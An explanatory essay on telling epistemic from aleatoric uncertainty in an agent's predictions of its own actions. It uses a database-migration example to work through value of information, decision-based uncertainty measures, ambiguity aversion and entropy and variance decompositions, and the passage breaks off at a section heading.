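# Telling ignorance from randomness in predictions of what an action will do

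## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty about an action's outcome?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a predictor's lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when the predictor knows everything that its description of the situation allows it to know. Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers use the two terms to classify the reasons a forecast is uncertain. Either kind can affect any forecast, including an agent's forecast of what its own action will do. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program that runs on a language model.

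Suppose such a program has to change the structure of a live database, and can do so by running a migration script (code that rewrites the database's tables). The program estimates a 20% chance that the script will fail. Two quite different situations could produce that estimate.

In Case A the script is sound, but it fails when the network connection to the database times out, which happens at random in one run out of five. The agent knows this rate, but nothing it could look up beforehand would show whether the next run will fail.

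In Case B the network is reliable. The script either always works on this database or always fails, depending on a database setting the agent has not checked. From what it knows of similar databases, the agent estimates a 20% chance that the setting will make the script fail.

Both agents forecast an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure. A good track record would not distinguish the agents either. If the Case B agent judges well, about one in five of the databases that look like this one will have the bad setting, so its 20% forecasts will come true a fifth of the time, as they do in Case A.

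But once the Case B agent reads the setting, its 20% becomes 0% or 100%, while the Case A agent has nothing to read. After one failure that leaves the database unchanged, the Case A agent still gives the next run a 20% chance of failing, but the Case B agent now expects every further run on this database to fail. The uncertainty is aleatoric in Case A and epistemic in Case B.

Unlike these pure cases, most real ones mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose timeouts spoil 10% of runs under one network configuration and 30% under another, and the agent considers both configurations equally likely. Its forecast is again 20%. Looking up the configuration would move the forecast to 10% or 30%, but never to zero. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow a similar contrast from weather forecasting, where a forecaster can be quite sure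 that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% with little confidence in that figure.

### World models and predictive distributions

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the result of an action from the current situation. It may be a neural network trained on records of past actions and their effects, or a language model asked what will happen. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe learned models more formally. Because the agent rarely sees the true state of its surroundings, the model condenses the agent's history of observations and past actions into an internal state $z$. Given $z$ and a candidate action $a$, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next states, observations, rewards and safety costs. These probabilities are the predictive distribution. For the migration script, the only outcome of interest is $y$, success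 or failure, so the distribution $p(y \mid z, a)$ consists of two numbers, 0.8 and 0.2.

Researchers already build systems that produce such distributions for software. *MLE-World* (2026) uses a language model to predict, before a machine-learning experiment runs, whether it will finish cleanly or stop with an error. The model reads the experiment's code and details of the environment it would run in. The first token (word or piece of a word) of its answer names the predicted type of error, or a clean run. The system takes the model's probability for each of these possible first tokens and rescales them so that they sum to one. It then computes the probability of a clean run and an uncertainty score, which is the total probability of every outcome except the most likely one. For the migration script, the uncertainty score would be 0.2 in both Case A and Case B. The score is a sensible summary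 of how likely the best guess is to be wrong, but it doesn't show why.

The same goes for entropy, the most common measure of how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

It is zero when one outcome is certain and, with two outcomes, reaches its maximum of one bit when they are equally likely. A 20% chance of failure gives

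$$H = -0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722 \text{ bits}.$$

Entropy is not always the measure of spread an agent should care about. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) make the measure depend on the agent's decision by defining uncertainty as the loss the agent expects from the best choice given its beliefs. This measure is entropy if the agent must state probabilities and is scored by logarithmic loss, and variance if it must name a single number and is scored by squared error. Changing the measure would not help with the migration script, though, because the predictive distribution is the same in both cases, and so is anything computed from it alone.

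In Case B, the agent knows the rule that the script works under one setting and fails under the other, but it doesn't know which setting the database currently has. It could instead have read the setting and not known what the script does under it. Both gaps count as epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, like most of the machine-learning literature, mean ignorance of the rule when they write of ignorance about the best model, but an unread setting matters just as much to an agent in the middle of a task.

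### From dice to neural networks

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are much older than machine learning. "Aleatoric", which engineers usually write as "aleatory", comes from the Latin *alea*, dice, and "epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. An old ambiguity in the notion of probability underlies the distinction, and it is the subject of the philosopher Ian Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). As Daston (2007) summarizes Hacking's puzzle in *The History of Emergences*, the word "probability" has meant both a degree of belief and the frequency with which something happens since about 1660, and people persistently conflate the two. Daston's example is a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow, which could mean that the meteorologists are 70 percent certain of rain or that rain fell on 70 percent of similar days in the past. Other readings have advocates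 too. The standard mathematics of probability fits either interpretation, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Engineers who estimate the risk of rare disasters handle this ambiguity by modeling the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In *Uncertainty*, a set of training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts treat the events that could start a reactor accident as arriving at random, at some average frequency, much as radioactive atoms decay. The aleatory uncertainty is about when the next event will happen, which even someone who knew the frequency exactly couldn't predict. Nobody knows the frequency exactly, so the analysts also put a probability distribution over its possible values to represent their epistemic uncertainty. Likewise, the agent that knows timeouts are random but not how frequent they are has both kinds of uncertainty.

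In earthquake engineering, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) made separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty a basic part of their method in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*. A panel that reviewed their work objected, in the National Academies chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty*, that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which of several legitimate models the analyst picks, even when the total uncertainty hardly changes.

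Machine learning researchers adopted the terms late. Bickford Smith and colleagues find them in papers from 2012 and 2014, and date their popularity to work by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues write in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) that the meaning narrowed. For the engineers, knowledge could include expert judgement, new variables or a better type of model. With large neural networks, many researchers came to assume that the model was flexible enough to represent the truth, so only its parameter values remained to be learned, and the remedy for ignorance was more training data. That assumption fits the migration agent badly, because the information it lacks in Case B is one setting on one database.

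### Reducible and irreducible

Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A reader who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the second question (it means "head"), and no such source exists for the first. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, draws the same distinction for language models, explaining that no extra context or training data would let a model do better than 50% on a fair coin, whereas well-chosen examples, in training or in the prompt, can reduce uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge.

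This works as a first approximation and sorts Cases A and B correctly, but it doesn't specify who would reduce the uncertainty or how. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, therefore make the label depend on whether the modeller sees a possibility of reducing the uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues point out that even the roll of a fair die, a stock example of pure chance, would be predictable if one could measure every relevant physical quantity. They conclude that the labels hold relative to a model and its data.

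This is why the definition of aleatoric uncertainty has to mention a description of the situation. In the migration example, the description includes the database's settings because the agent can read them. If the description left them out, Case B would start to look like chance. *World Models* (2026), another survey, lists "unobserved variables" among the reasons why the same action in the same state can turn out differently, and it classifies all of those reasons as aleatoric uncertainty. An unread setting is one such variable. Case A could also be relabelled, since an agent can sometimes act to reduce the effect of noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of repeating a query to an unreliable online service.

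### Why predicting one's own action is different

Most of the theory was developed for a more passive task. In the standard setting that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe, a learner receives examples from a fixed source and then predicts the answer to a new query. An agent picks its own queries, because it decides which actions to consider and which to take, and that choice can make errors worse. Suppose an agent has ten candidate scripts and runs the one with the lowest predicted chance of failure. If some predictions are too low and others too high, the chosen script's prediction is more likely than the rest to be too low. Wang and colleagues describe more generally how a planner that optimises against a world model can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In their example, a robot's internal state has lost track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model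 predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and by the time the error shows there may be too little room to stop, whereas in a purely passive forecast the same error would only reduce accuracy.

An agent usually sees only one outcome of the action it took and none of the outcomes of the actions it didn't take, which gives it very little to learn from. Suppose the agent is unsure whether it is in Case A or Case B. The script has a 20% probability of failing in both, so seeing it fail or succeed doesn't change the odds between the two cases. An error message that mentioned a timeout would be informative, but that is additional evidence beyond whether the script failed.

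It may also be impossible to run the script again. A failed migration can leave tables half rewritten, so a second attempt would start from a different state and wouldn't repeat the first. Some of the damage may be permanent. By contrast, a weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain sees a new outcome every day, and the forecasts don't affect the weather.

The agent can often look before it acts. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separates *pragmatic* actions, which advance the agent's goal, from *epistemic* actions, which gather information about the current state. Its example is a car about to change lanes with an unchecked blind spot. A world model that only simulates the lane change may happen to produce only futures in which the lane is free, and the driver may then pull out into another car. Even if some simulated futures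 did contain a collision, the agent could not tell whether the variation among them came from ignorance of what is in the blind spot now or from chance in how the traffic moves next.

Their remedy is to let the agent directly consult the model's beliefs about the present. In one of their test environments, a text-based game about household tasks, the object the agent needs may be in any of several closed containers, and the belief is a probability for each container. If there are five equally likely cabinets, each starts at 20%, and when the agent opens one and finds it empty, the other four rise to 25%. The agents, which ran on language models, did better with access to such beliefs. However, Kumar and colleagues wrote the belief-tracking rules by hand for each game, so the result shows that correct beliefs help an agent, but not whether a world model can learn them.

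The two kinds of uncertainty might not be worth telling apart if an agent could not gather more information. The National Academies' panel observes that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before the toss and on a coin that has landed but is still covered, although the uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic. The two migration agents are in the same position as long as their only options are to run the script or leave it alone. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept the argument for an agent that is forced to decide, but reply that agents can often refuse the decision, put it off, or first do something to reduce their uncertainty, as the Case B agent can by reading the setting.

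## Why does the kind of uncertainty decide whether to check, abstain or act?

The two migration agents should behave differently once they have a third option, which is to read the database's settings before deciding. Suppose a successful migration is worth 10 points, a failed one costs 20, and leaving the database alone is worth 0. Running the script at once then has an expected value of

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$$

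points in both cases, so an agent that had to choose immediately should run it.

If the Case B agent reads the setting first, there is an 80% chance that it finds a good setting, runs the script and gains 10 points, and a 20% chance that it finds a bad one, leaves the database alone and gains 0. Its expected gain is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$ points, which is 4 more than it gets by running the script blind. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 4 points' worth of time, computing or the patience of a colleague who has access to get the reading. The Case A agent would still face a 20% chance of a timeout after reading every setting. It would run the script whatever it read, so the reading is worth nothing to it.

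### The value of information

Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). The statistician Morris DeGroot gives a compact derivation in *Changes in Utility as Information*. Let $\theta$ be the unknown fact, $b$ the agent's belief about it (a probability for each possible value), and $U(\theta, d)$ the utility of decision $d$ when the fact is $\theta$. An agent that decides now can expect

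$$V(b) = \max_d \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\,[U(\theta, d)] .$$

A check with result $x$ changes the belief from $b$ to $b_x$. The agent doesn't yet know which result it will get, so it averages over them:

$$\text{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_x[V(b_x)] - V(b) .$$

For the Case B agent this is 8 − 4 = 4.

The value of information, before subtracting the cost of the check, is never negative. Let $d^*$ be the agent's best choice without the check. The agent could always run the check, ignore the result and choose $d^*$ anyway, and averaged over the possible results that plan is worth exactly $V(b)$. Picking the best option after each result does at least as well:

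$$V(b) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{E}[U(\theta, d^*) \mid x]\big] \le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(\theta, d) \mid x]\big] .$$

The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* give this proof and add that the two sides are equal only if no result would change the agent's choice. The proof assumes that checking doesn't change the situation, so a diagnostic query that locked the tables and made the migration more likely to fail would need a separate calculation.

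Bad news can be valuable even when it lowers the agent's expected score. When the Case B agent finds a bad setting, its expected score falls from 4 points to 0. DeGroot argues that one should compare the new choice with the old one, given what the agent now knows. Without the news, the agent would have run the script and lost 20 points, so the bad news is worth 20. Good news doesn't change the agent's choice, so it is worth 0. The average value of the check is $0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 0 = 4$ points, as before.

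Now suppose a failed migration loses 60 points instead of 20, perhaps because customers' records would be lost. Running the script immediately has an expected value of $8 - 12 = -4$ points, so in Case A, where the agent can't learn more, it should leave the database alone. In Case B the agent should read the setting, because it can still expect 8 points by doing so. The table gives the expected values before subtracting the points lost by reading the setting.

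| | Run at once | Leave alone | Read settings, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, failure costs 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Case B, failure costs 20 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Case A, failure costs 60 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B, failure costs 60 | −4 | 0 | 8 |

If a failure loses the agent $L$ points, the value of reading the setting in Case B is the smaller of $0.2L$ and 8. It grows with $L$ until $L = 40$ and then stays flat. Below 40, the agent avoids a possible failure by reading the setting. Above 40, it would abstain without the reading and could miss a migration that would have worked. The entropy of the forecast is 0.722 bits for every $L$, and reading the setting always removes all of it, so the number of bits removed is a poor guide to the value of the reading.

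The agent should therefore check when some result could change its decision and the expected gain is larger than the value lost by checking. If not, it should act when acting has a higher expected value than abstaining, and otherwise abstain. For the migration, acting beats abstaining when the chance of failure is below $10/(10+L)$, where $L$ is the loss from a failure. That threshold is one in three when the loss is 20 and one in seven when it is 60. Handing the decision to a database administrator also counts as abstaining, though it may be worth more than 0 if the administrator can find out something the agent can't.

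### Ignorance that is not worth removing

An agent can be very ignorant and still have no reason to check. In the mixed case, the timeout rate is 10% or 30%, with equal probability, depending on the network configuration. If a failure loses 20 points, running the script has an expected value of 7 points under the better configuration and 1 point under the worse. The agent should run it either way, so checking the configuration gains nothing. If a failure loses 60 points, the expected values are 3 and −11. An agent that checks first will run the script only under the better configuration, which is half the time, and can expect 1.5 points, while one that doesn't check should abstain and get 0.

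A weak test can instead lose its value as the stakes rise. Suppose the Case B agent can't read the setting but can rehearse the migration on a copy of the database. The rehearsal never raises a false alarm, but it exposes a bad setting only one time in five, so a clean rehearsal lowers the chance of failure only from 20% to about 17%. If failure loses 20 points, the agent runs the script after a clean rehearsal and abstains after an alarm, and the rehearsal raises its expected payoff by 0.8 points. If failure loses 60 points, a 17% risk is still too high, so the agent abstains whatever the rehearsal shows, and the rehearsal adds nothing.

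*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) discusses a medical example from Spiegelhalter. A patient arrives at a specialist clinic where 10% of referred patients have gastric cancer. The specialist may reasonably delay an endoscopy (passing a camera into the stomach) until the patient has answered some questions. If the answers leave the estimate at 10%, it can then be reasonable to go ahead, because no further question would change the estimate much.

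Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer any questions. Asking more won't change the specialist's estimate for this patient either, but Pearl doesn't think the refusal makes the 10% any more secure. On his account, confidence in a probability depends on how much it would shift under the various conditions the patient might have, and the specialist is as unsure of those conditions as before. Because asking can't reduce this ignorance, the specialist has to decide using the 10% estimate.

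A question can also be worth asking for reasons that have little to do with ignorance about the outcome. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has positive information value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent is authorized to do, or what its later actions are worth. In Case A, the database owner can't tell the agent whether the next run will time out, but may authorize it to postpone the migration until the network is quieter, which gives it a better option than the ones it had.

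### What a check costs

Checks can fail too. Suppose the command that reads the setting returns an error half the time, at random, and each attempt takes $c$ points off the agent's score. If a failed migration loses 20 points, the Case B agent gains 4 points from a successful reading, so one attempt is worth making if $c$ is below 2. A failed attempt doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so another attempt is just as worthwhile, and the agent should keep trying until it gets an answer. It will need two attempts on average, for an expected net gain of $4 - 2c$. *Sequential Decisions* works through a problem of this form and shows that stopping as soon as the answer arrives is better than fixing the number of attempts in advance, since a fixed plan sometimes continues after the agent already knows the answer.

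When the source is a person, checking also takes that person's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) subtracts one penalty for asking the question and another for answering it. It also counts the information an agent gets by acting first and letting the user correct it. If mistakes are easy to undo, an agent may find out what the user wants with less effort by attempting the task than by asking.

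Dong and colleagues built the rule into agents that run on two language models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent starts with a list of possibilities, such as the 15 diseases a patient might have, and the language model gives each a probability. For each question the agent might ask, the model estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities. The agent uses these estimates to calculate the value of each question minus a penalty for asking it. If the highest result is positive, the agent asks that question. Otherwise, it stops asking and commits to a decision.

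They compared the value-of-information agent with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, judged for themselves whether they were ready, or kept asking until their stated confidence passed a threshold. The tasks were a guessing game with 100 animals, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and shopping online, and the researchers varied the penalty for asking a question. The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is a fairly strong result because the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each task and penalty, while their own method needed no tuning.

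The calculation also accounts for the stakes, which a confidence threshold ignores. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal, so the same doubt could justify more questions about a diagnosis. An agent that runs any script with at least an 80% chance of success would run the migration script whether failure would lose it 20 points or 60. However, questions could uncover the missing facts in all four tasks, so the experiments don't show whether these agents would recognise a situation like Case A, where no question helps.

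Much research on language models doesn't address this kind of choice. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) observe that most methods estimate total uncertainty, and that researchers mostly judge them by how well they help decide which answers to accept or reject. In the migration example with failure at 60 points, an agent with only a total score and the option to refuse would abstain in both cases. It would be right in Case A, but in Case B it would give up 8 points minus the cost of one reading. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues want systems to resolve uncertainty where they can, by asking for clarification or looking things up. In one of their examples, a household robot asks the user about ambiguous requests and declines the ones it can't carry out.

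### Measuring uncertainty by the decision

Since a check is worth different amounts for different decisions, it makes sense to let the decision determine how the agent measures uncertainty in the first place. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* does this by starting from a loss $\ell(a, y)$, the cost of having chosen $a$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Given a predictive distribution $p$, the agent picks the choice with the lowest expected loss, and that lowest expected loss is its uncertainty:

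$$h[p] = \min_a \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\ell(a, y)] .$$

Under squared error, the agent does best to name the mean of $p$, and its expected loss is then the variance. Under logarithmic loss, the agent is penalized by $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so it does best to report its real beliefs, and its expected loss is then the entropy. DeGroot includes a simpler case in which the agent names one outcome and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent should name the most likely outcome, and its chance of being wrong is then the uncertainty score that MLE-World computes.

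For the migration, the loss is the number of points by which the agent's choice falls short of the best choice for the outcome that occurs. It is 20 points if the agent runs a script that fails, 10 if the agent leaves the database alone when the script would have worked, and zero otherwise. With a 20% chance of failure, the expected loss is $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ points for running the script and $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ for leaving the database alone. The uncertainty is the smaller of the two, 4 points. If a failed run loses 60 points instead of 20, the expected losses are 12 and 8, and the uncertainty is 8 points.

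These totals, like the entropy, are the same in Case A and Case B. The cases differ in how much of the total a check can remove. On average, new data $x$ reduces the uncertainty by

$$h[p] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h[p_x]\big] ,$$

where $p_x$ is the forecast after seeing $x$. In Case B, reading the setting takes the uncertainty from 4 points, or 8, down to zero, and in Case A it removes nothing. This reduction is the value of information again, written in losses instead of gains. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that it coincides with what Raiffa and Schlaifer called the expected value of sample information, provided the agent updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

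On this view, an agent can't say how much of its uncertainty is reducible until it has specified a loss, a way of learning from data and a way of obtaining data. How it obtains data depends on its acquisition class, the set of ways it can get more data, such as a tool call or a question to the user. Entropy is still a legitimate measure of uncertainty, but using it means choosing a decision problem. DeGroot makes the same point about measures of information that seem to depend only on beliefs, since every reasonably well-behaved one corresponds to some decision with some payoff. An agent that seeks whatever reduces entropy most acts as if someone will grade its forecasts by logarithmic loss, which isn't what the owner of a database cares about.

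The agent computes all of these quantities from its own beliefs, which is a serious weakness because those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the Case B agent wrongly puts the chance of a bad setting at 1%. If failure loses 20 points, it will value the reading at $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$ points and skip a check that costs 1 point, even though the check is worth 4 points under the right probability. The calculation can't reveal the mistake because it uses the wrong probability. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore calls for testing a model's forecasts against outside evidence. It also argues that mutual information, the usual estimate of the reducible part, can be badly wrong when the model has seen little data.

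### One run and ten runs

An agent that maximises expected utility and has nothing to check needs only the overall 20% chance of failure for a single decision, as in the bet on the covered coin. If the script fails at rate $r$, and success earns 10 points while failure loses 20, running it is worth $10(1 - r) - 20r = 10 - 30r$. An agent unsure of $r$ averages this value over its beliefs, and because the expression is linear in $r$, only the average rate matters. Running the script is worth 4 points whether the rate is exactly 20%, equally likely to be 10% or 30%, or has a one-in-five chance of being 100% and is otherwise zero. Pearl reaches the same conclusion for a bet on the next toss of a coin that may be biased either way. More generally, *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) shows that probabilities of probabilities can always be replaced by ordinary probabilities over a larger set of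 possibilities.

Even when the agent can't check, the distinction matters again if it runs the script more than once. Suppose it has ten databases to migrate. In Case A, each run has an independent 20% chance of a timeout. In Case B, all ten databases share the same unread setting, so the runs all work or all fail. If each failure loses 20 points, the agent can expect 40 points in total in both cases, but the probability that all ten runs fail is $0.2^{10}$ in Case A, about 1 in 10 million, and 20% in Case B. The Case A agent has a 12% chance of a net loss, which takes at least four failures. Most of those losses are small, whereas any loss in Case B is 200 points.

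If the agent must commit to all ten runs at once and simply adds up the points, it should still be indifferent between the two cases, but few owners would be. A company that could absorb a loss of 50 points but not 200 has good reason to prefer Case A.

Usually the agent can also run the scripts one at a time and use the first run as a check. In Case B it migrates one database and stops if that fails, which raises its expected score from 40 points to $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 20 = 76$. If a failure loses 60 points, the Case B agent should refuse to migrate a database without checking first when there is only one to do. When there are ten, it should try one, because its expected score is $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 60 = 68$. The Case A agent should leave all ten alone, because the first run tells it nothing about the others.

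Retrying on a single database can reverse the advantage. Suppose a failed run rolls itself back and loses only 2 points, and the agent can retry without limit. A single run has an expected value of 7.6 points in both cases. In Case A, the agent should keep trying until a run succeeds, which raises the expected value to 9.5. In Case B, a retry after a failure would fail too, so the expected value stays at 7.6.

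Shared causes also matter within one long task. Ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed with probability 11% if they are independent, but with probability 80% if one common fact decides them all. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* therefore warns against inferring the reliability of a whole task from well-calibrated forecasts of its steps. In its experiments on four language models, with tasks of up to 50 steps, errors at different steps were correlated. It argues that an agent partway through a task should give less weight to how likely the task is to fail than to whether intervening now would change the result. This is close to what the value of information measures.

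### Caution about unknown probabilities

Some decision theorists would treat the two cases differently even for a single run with nothing to check. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a version in which an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a correct bet pays 10. Between black and red, many people would rather bet on black. Between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", they would rather bet on "red or yellow".

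No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring black to red means thinking black is more likely than red, but preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" means thinking the opposite, since yellow counts equally in both bets. Both preferred bets have known odds, one in three for black and two in three for "red or yellow". Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that reasonable people make such choices deliberately and that a simple decision rule can describe them. Economists call not knowing the odds "ambiguity" and the dislike of it "ambiguity aversion".

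The most popular formal version, according to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, is the rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), now usually called maxmin expected utility. Instead of one probability distribution the agent has a set $C$ of them. It rates each option $f$ by its worst expected utility over the set and chooses the option with the best rating:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \, \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] .$$

For the urn, $C$ contains every possible split of the 80 red and yellow balls. Betting on black is worth 3.33, and betting on red is worth 0 because there may be no red balls. Betting on "red or yellow" is worth 6.67, and betting on "black or yellow" is worth 3.33. The rule reproduces the choices Ellsberg described.

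The two migration agents also act differently under the maxmin rule. The Case A agent knows the failure rate is 20%, so it runs the script for an expected 4 points. Suppose the Case B agent also estimates 20%, but can say only that the chance of a bad setting lies between 5% and 40%. At 40%, running the script is worth $6 - 8 = -2$, so an agent that follows the maxmin rule doesn't run it. An expected-utility maximiser that averages the range to 20% does.

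Defenders of expected utility reply that this caution causes worse problems when the agent can learn something before it bets. Suppose the agent in the urn example already holds a ticket worth 10 points if the ball is yellow, and can add a bet on black or on red. Before the draw it prefers red, because the ticket and a bet on red together cover "red or yellow", which is worth 6.67. Now suppose someone will first announce whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, and the agent updates each distribution in its set, the chance of black is at least one in three while the chance of red could be zero, so the agent will bet on black. Before the announcement, that plan covers "black or yellow" and is worth only 3.33. An agent that foresees this switch would give up as much as 3.33 points to avoid hearing the announcement.

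The agent could avoid this by sticking to red whatever it hears. But without the ticket it would have chosen black, so its choice between black and red now depends on a ticket that can no longer pay. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a similar example, in which the agent has paid for the prize on yellow. They argue that ambiguity-averse agents either turn down free information or let irrelevant sunk costs sway them, both of which they consider absurd.

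The theorem that free evidence never hurts depends on the agent having a single probability for everything. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts that ambiguity-averse people may reject free information, but considers this a natural trade-off when the odds are unknown. If an agent's main defence against ignorance is to look before it acts, I don't think matching cautious people's choices about the urn justifies giving it a rule that can favour not looking.

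Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain the urn choices without abandoning expected utility. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have rigged it, and people bring that sensible suspicion into an experiment where nobody can rig the bet. The suspicion could be justified for a migration script. If an attacker might have changed the setting, the record of similar databases is a poor guide to this one, and the agent should raise its 20% estimate before it calculates anything else.

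## How is total uncertainty split into two numbers, and do they come apart?

A predictor can distinguish Case A from Case B if it keeps its candidate models (the accounts of the situation it hasn't ruled out) as well as its forecast, which isn't enough on its own. It can then measure how uncertain each candidate's forecast is, which researchers usually call aleatoric uncertainty, and how much the candidates' forecasts differ, which they usually call epistemic uncertainty.

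Suppose that timeouts and an unread setting both matter. If the setting is right, the script fails 5% of the time, and if it is wrong, the script fails 80% of the time. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the setting is right. Its two candidate models give failure chances of 0.05 and 0.8, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so its overall forecast is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.20 ,$$

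the same as in Cases A and B.

### Splitting the entropy

Let $w_m$ be the weight of candidate $m$ and $p_m(y)$ the probability it gives to outcome $y$. The overall forecast is the weighted average $\bar p(y) = \sum_m w_m \, p_m(y)$, and the total uncertainty is its entropy. Writing out the average in front of the logarithm gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y) \log_2 \bar p(y) = -\sum_m w_m \sum_y p_m(y) \log_2 \bar p(y) .$$

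Now replace $\log_2 \bar p(y)$ with $\log_2 p_m(y) - \log_2 \frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}$, which is equal to it. The sum then falls into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \sum_m w_m H(p_m) + \sum_m w_m \sum_y p_m(y) \log_2 \frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)} .$$

The first part is the average entropy of the candidates' forecasts. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of those forecasts from the overall forecast, which measures how far they differ from it. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the candidates agree. It also equals the mutual information between the outcome and the model, the average amount by which learning which candidate is right reduces the outcome's entropy.

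In the example, the total is 0.7219 bits. The 5% candidate has an entropy of 0.2864 bits and the 80% candidate 0.7219, so the average is

$$0.8 \times 0.2864 + 0.2 \times 0.7219 \approx 0.3735 \text{ bits}.$$

The remaining 0.3484 bits are the mutual information. The weighted average of the candidates' distances from the overall forecast gives the same answer. The 5% candidate is 0.1355 bits away and the 80% candidate is 1.2 bits away, so the average is $0.8 \times 0.1355 + 0.2 \times 1.2 \approx 0.3484$ bits.

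Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the agent can expect to learn about the setting from one run. A failure would raise the probability of a bad setting from 20% to 80%, which leaves the agent as uncertain about the setting as before. A success would lower the probability to 5%. Averaged over the two results, the agent's entropy about the setting falls by the same 0.348 bits.

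### Splitting the variance

Variance splits in a parallel way. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and let $\mu_m$ be the failure chance under candidate $m$ and $\bar\mu$ the overall failure chance. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \sum_m w_m \, \mu_m (1 - \mu_m) + \sum_m w_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

The total variance is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. It is the sum of the candidates' average variance, $0.8 \times 0.0475 + 0.2 \times 0.16 = 0.07$, and the variance of their forecasts around the mean, $0.8 \times 0.15^2 + 0.2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.09$. An undated note, *Decompositions into "Unexplained" and "Explained" Uncertainty*, uses more neutral names for the two parts. Knowing the model would explain the 0.09 and leave the 0.07 unexplained.

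The table gives both splits for four beliefs that all imply a 20% chance of failure. In each cell, the part researchers label aleatoric comes first.

| Belief about the chance of failure | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: 20% for certain | 0.722 + 0 | 0.16 + 0 |
| 10% or 30%, equally likely | 0.675 + 0.047 | 0.15 + 0.01 |
| 5% (weight 0.8) or 80% (weight 0.2) | 0.374 + 0.348 | 0.07 + 0.09 |
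| Case B: 0% (weight 0.8) or 100% (weight 0.2) | 0 + 0.722 | 0 + 0.16 |

Cases A and B are the two extremes, and both splits get them right. In the third row, the epistemic share is 48% of the entropy but 56% of the variance, so whether a forecast's uncertainty is mostly epistemic depends on the measure.

### Where the candidates come from

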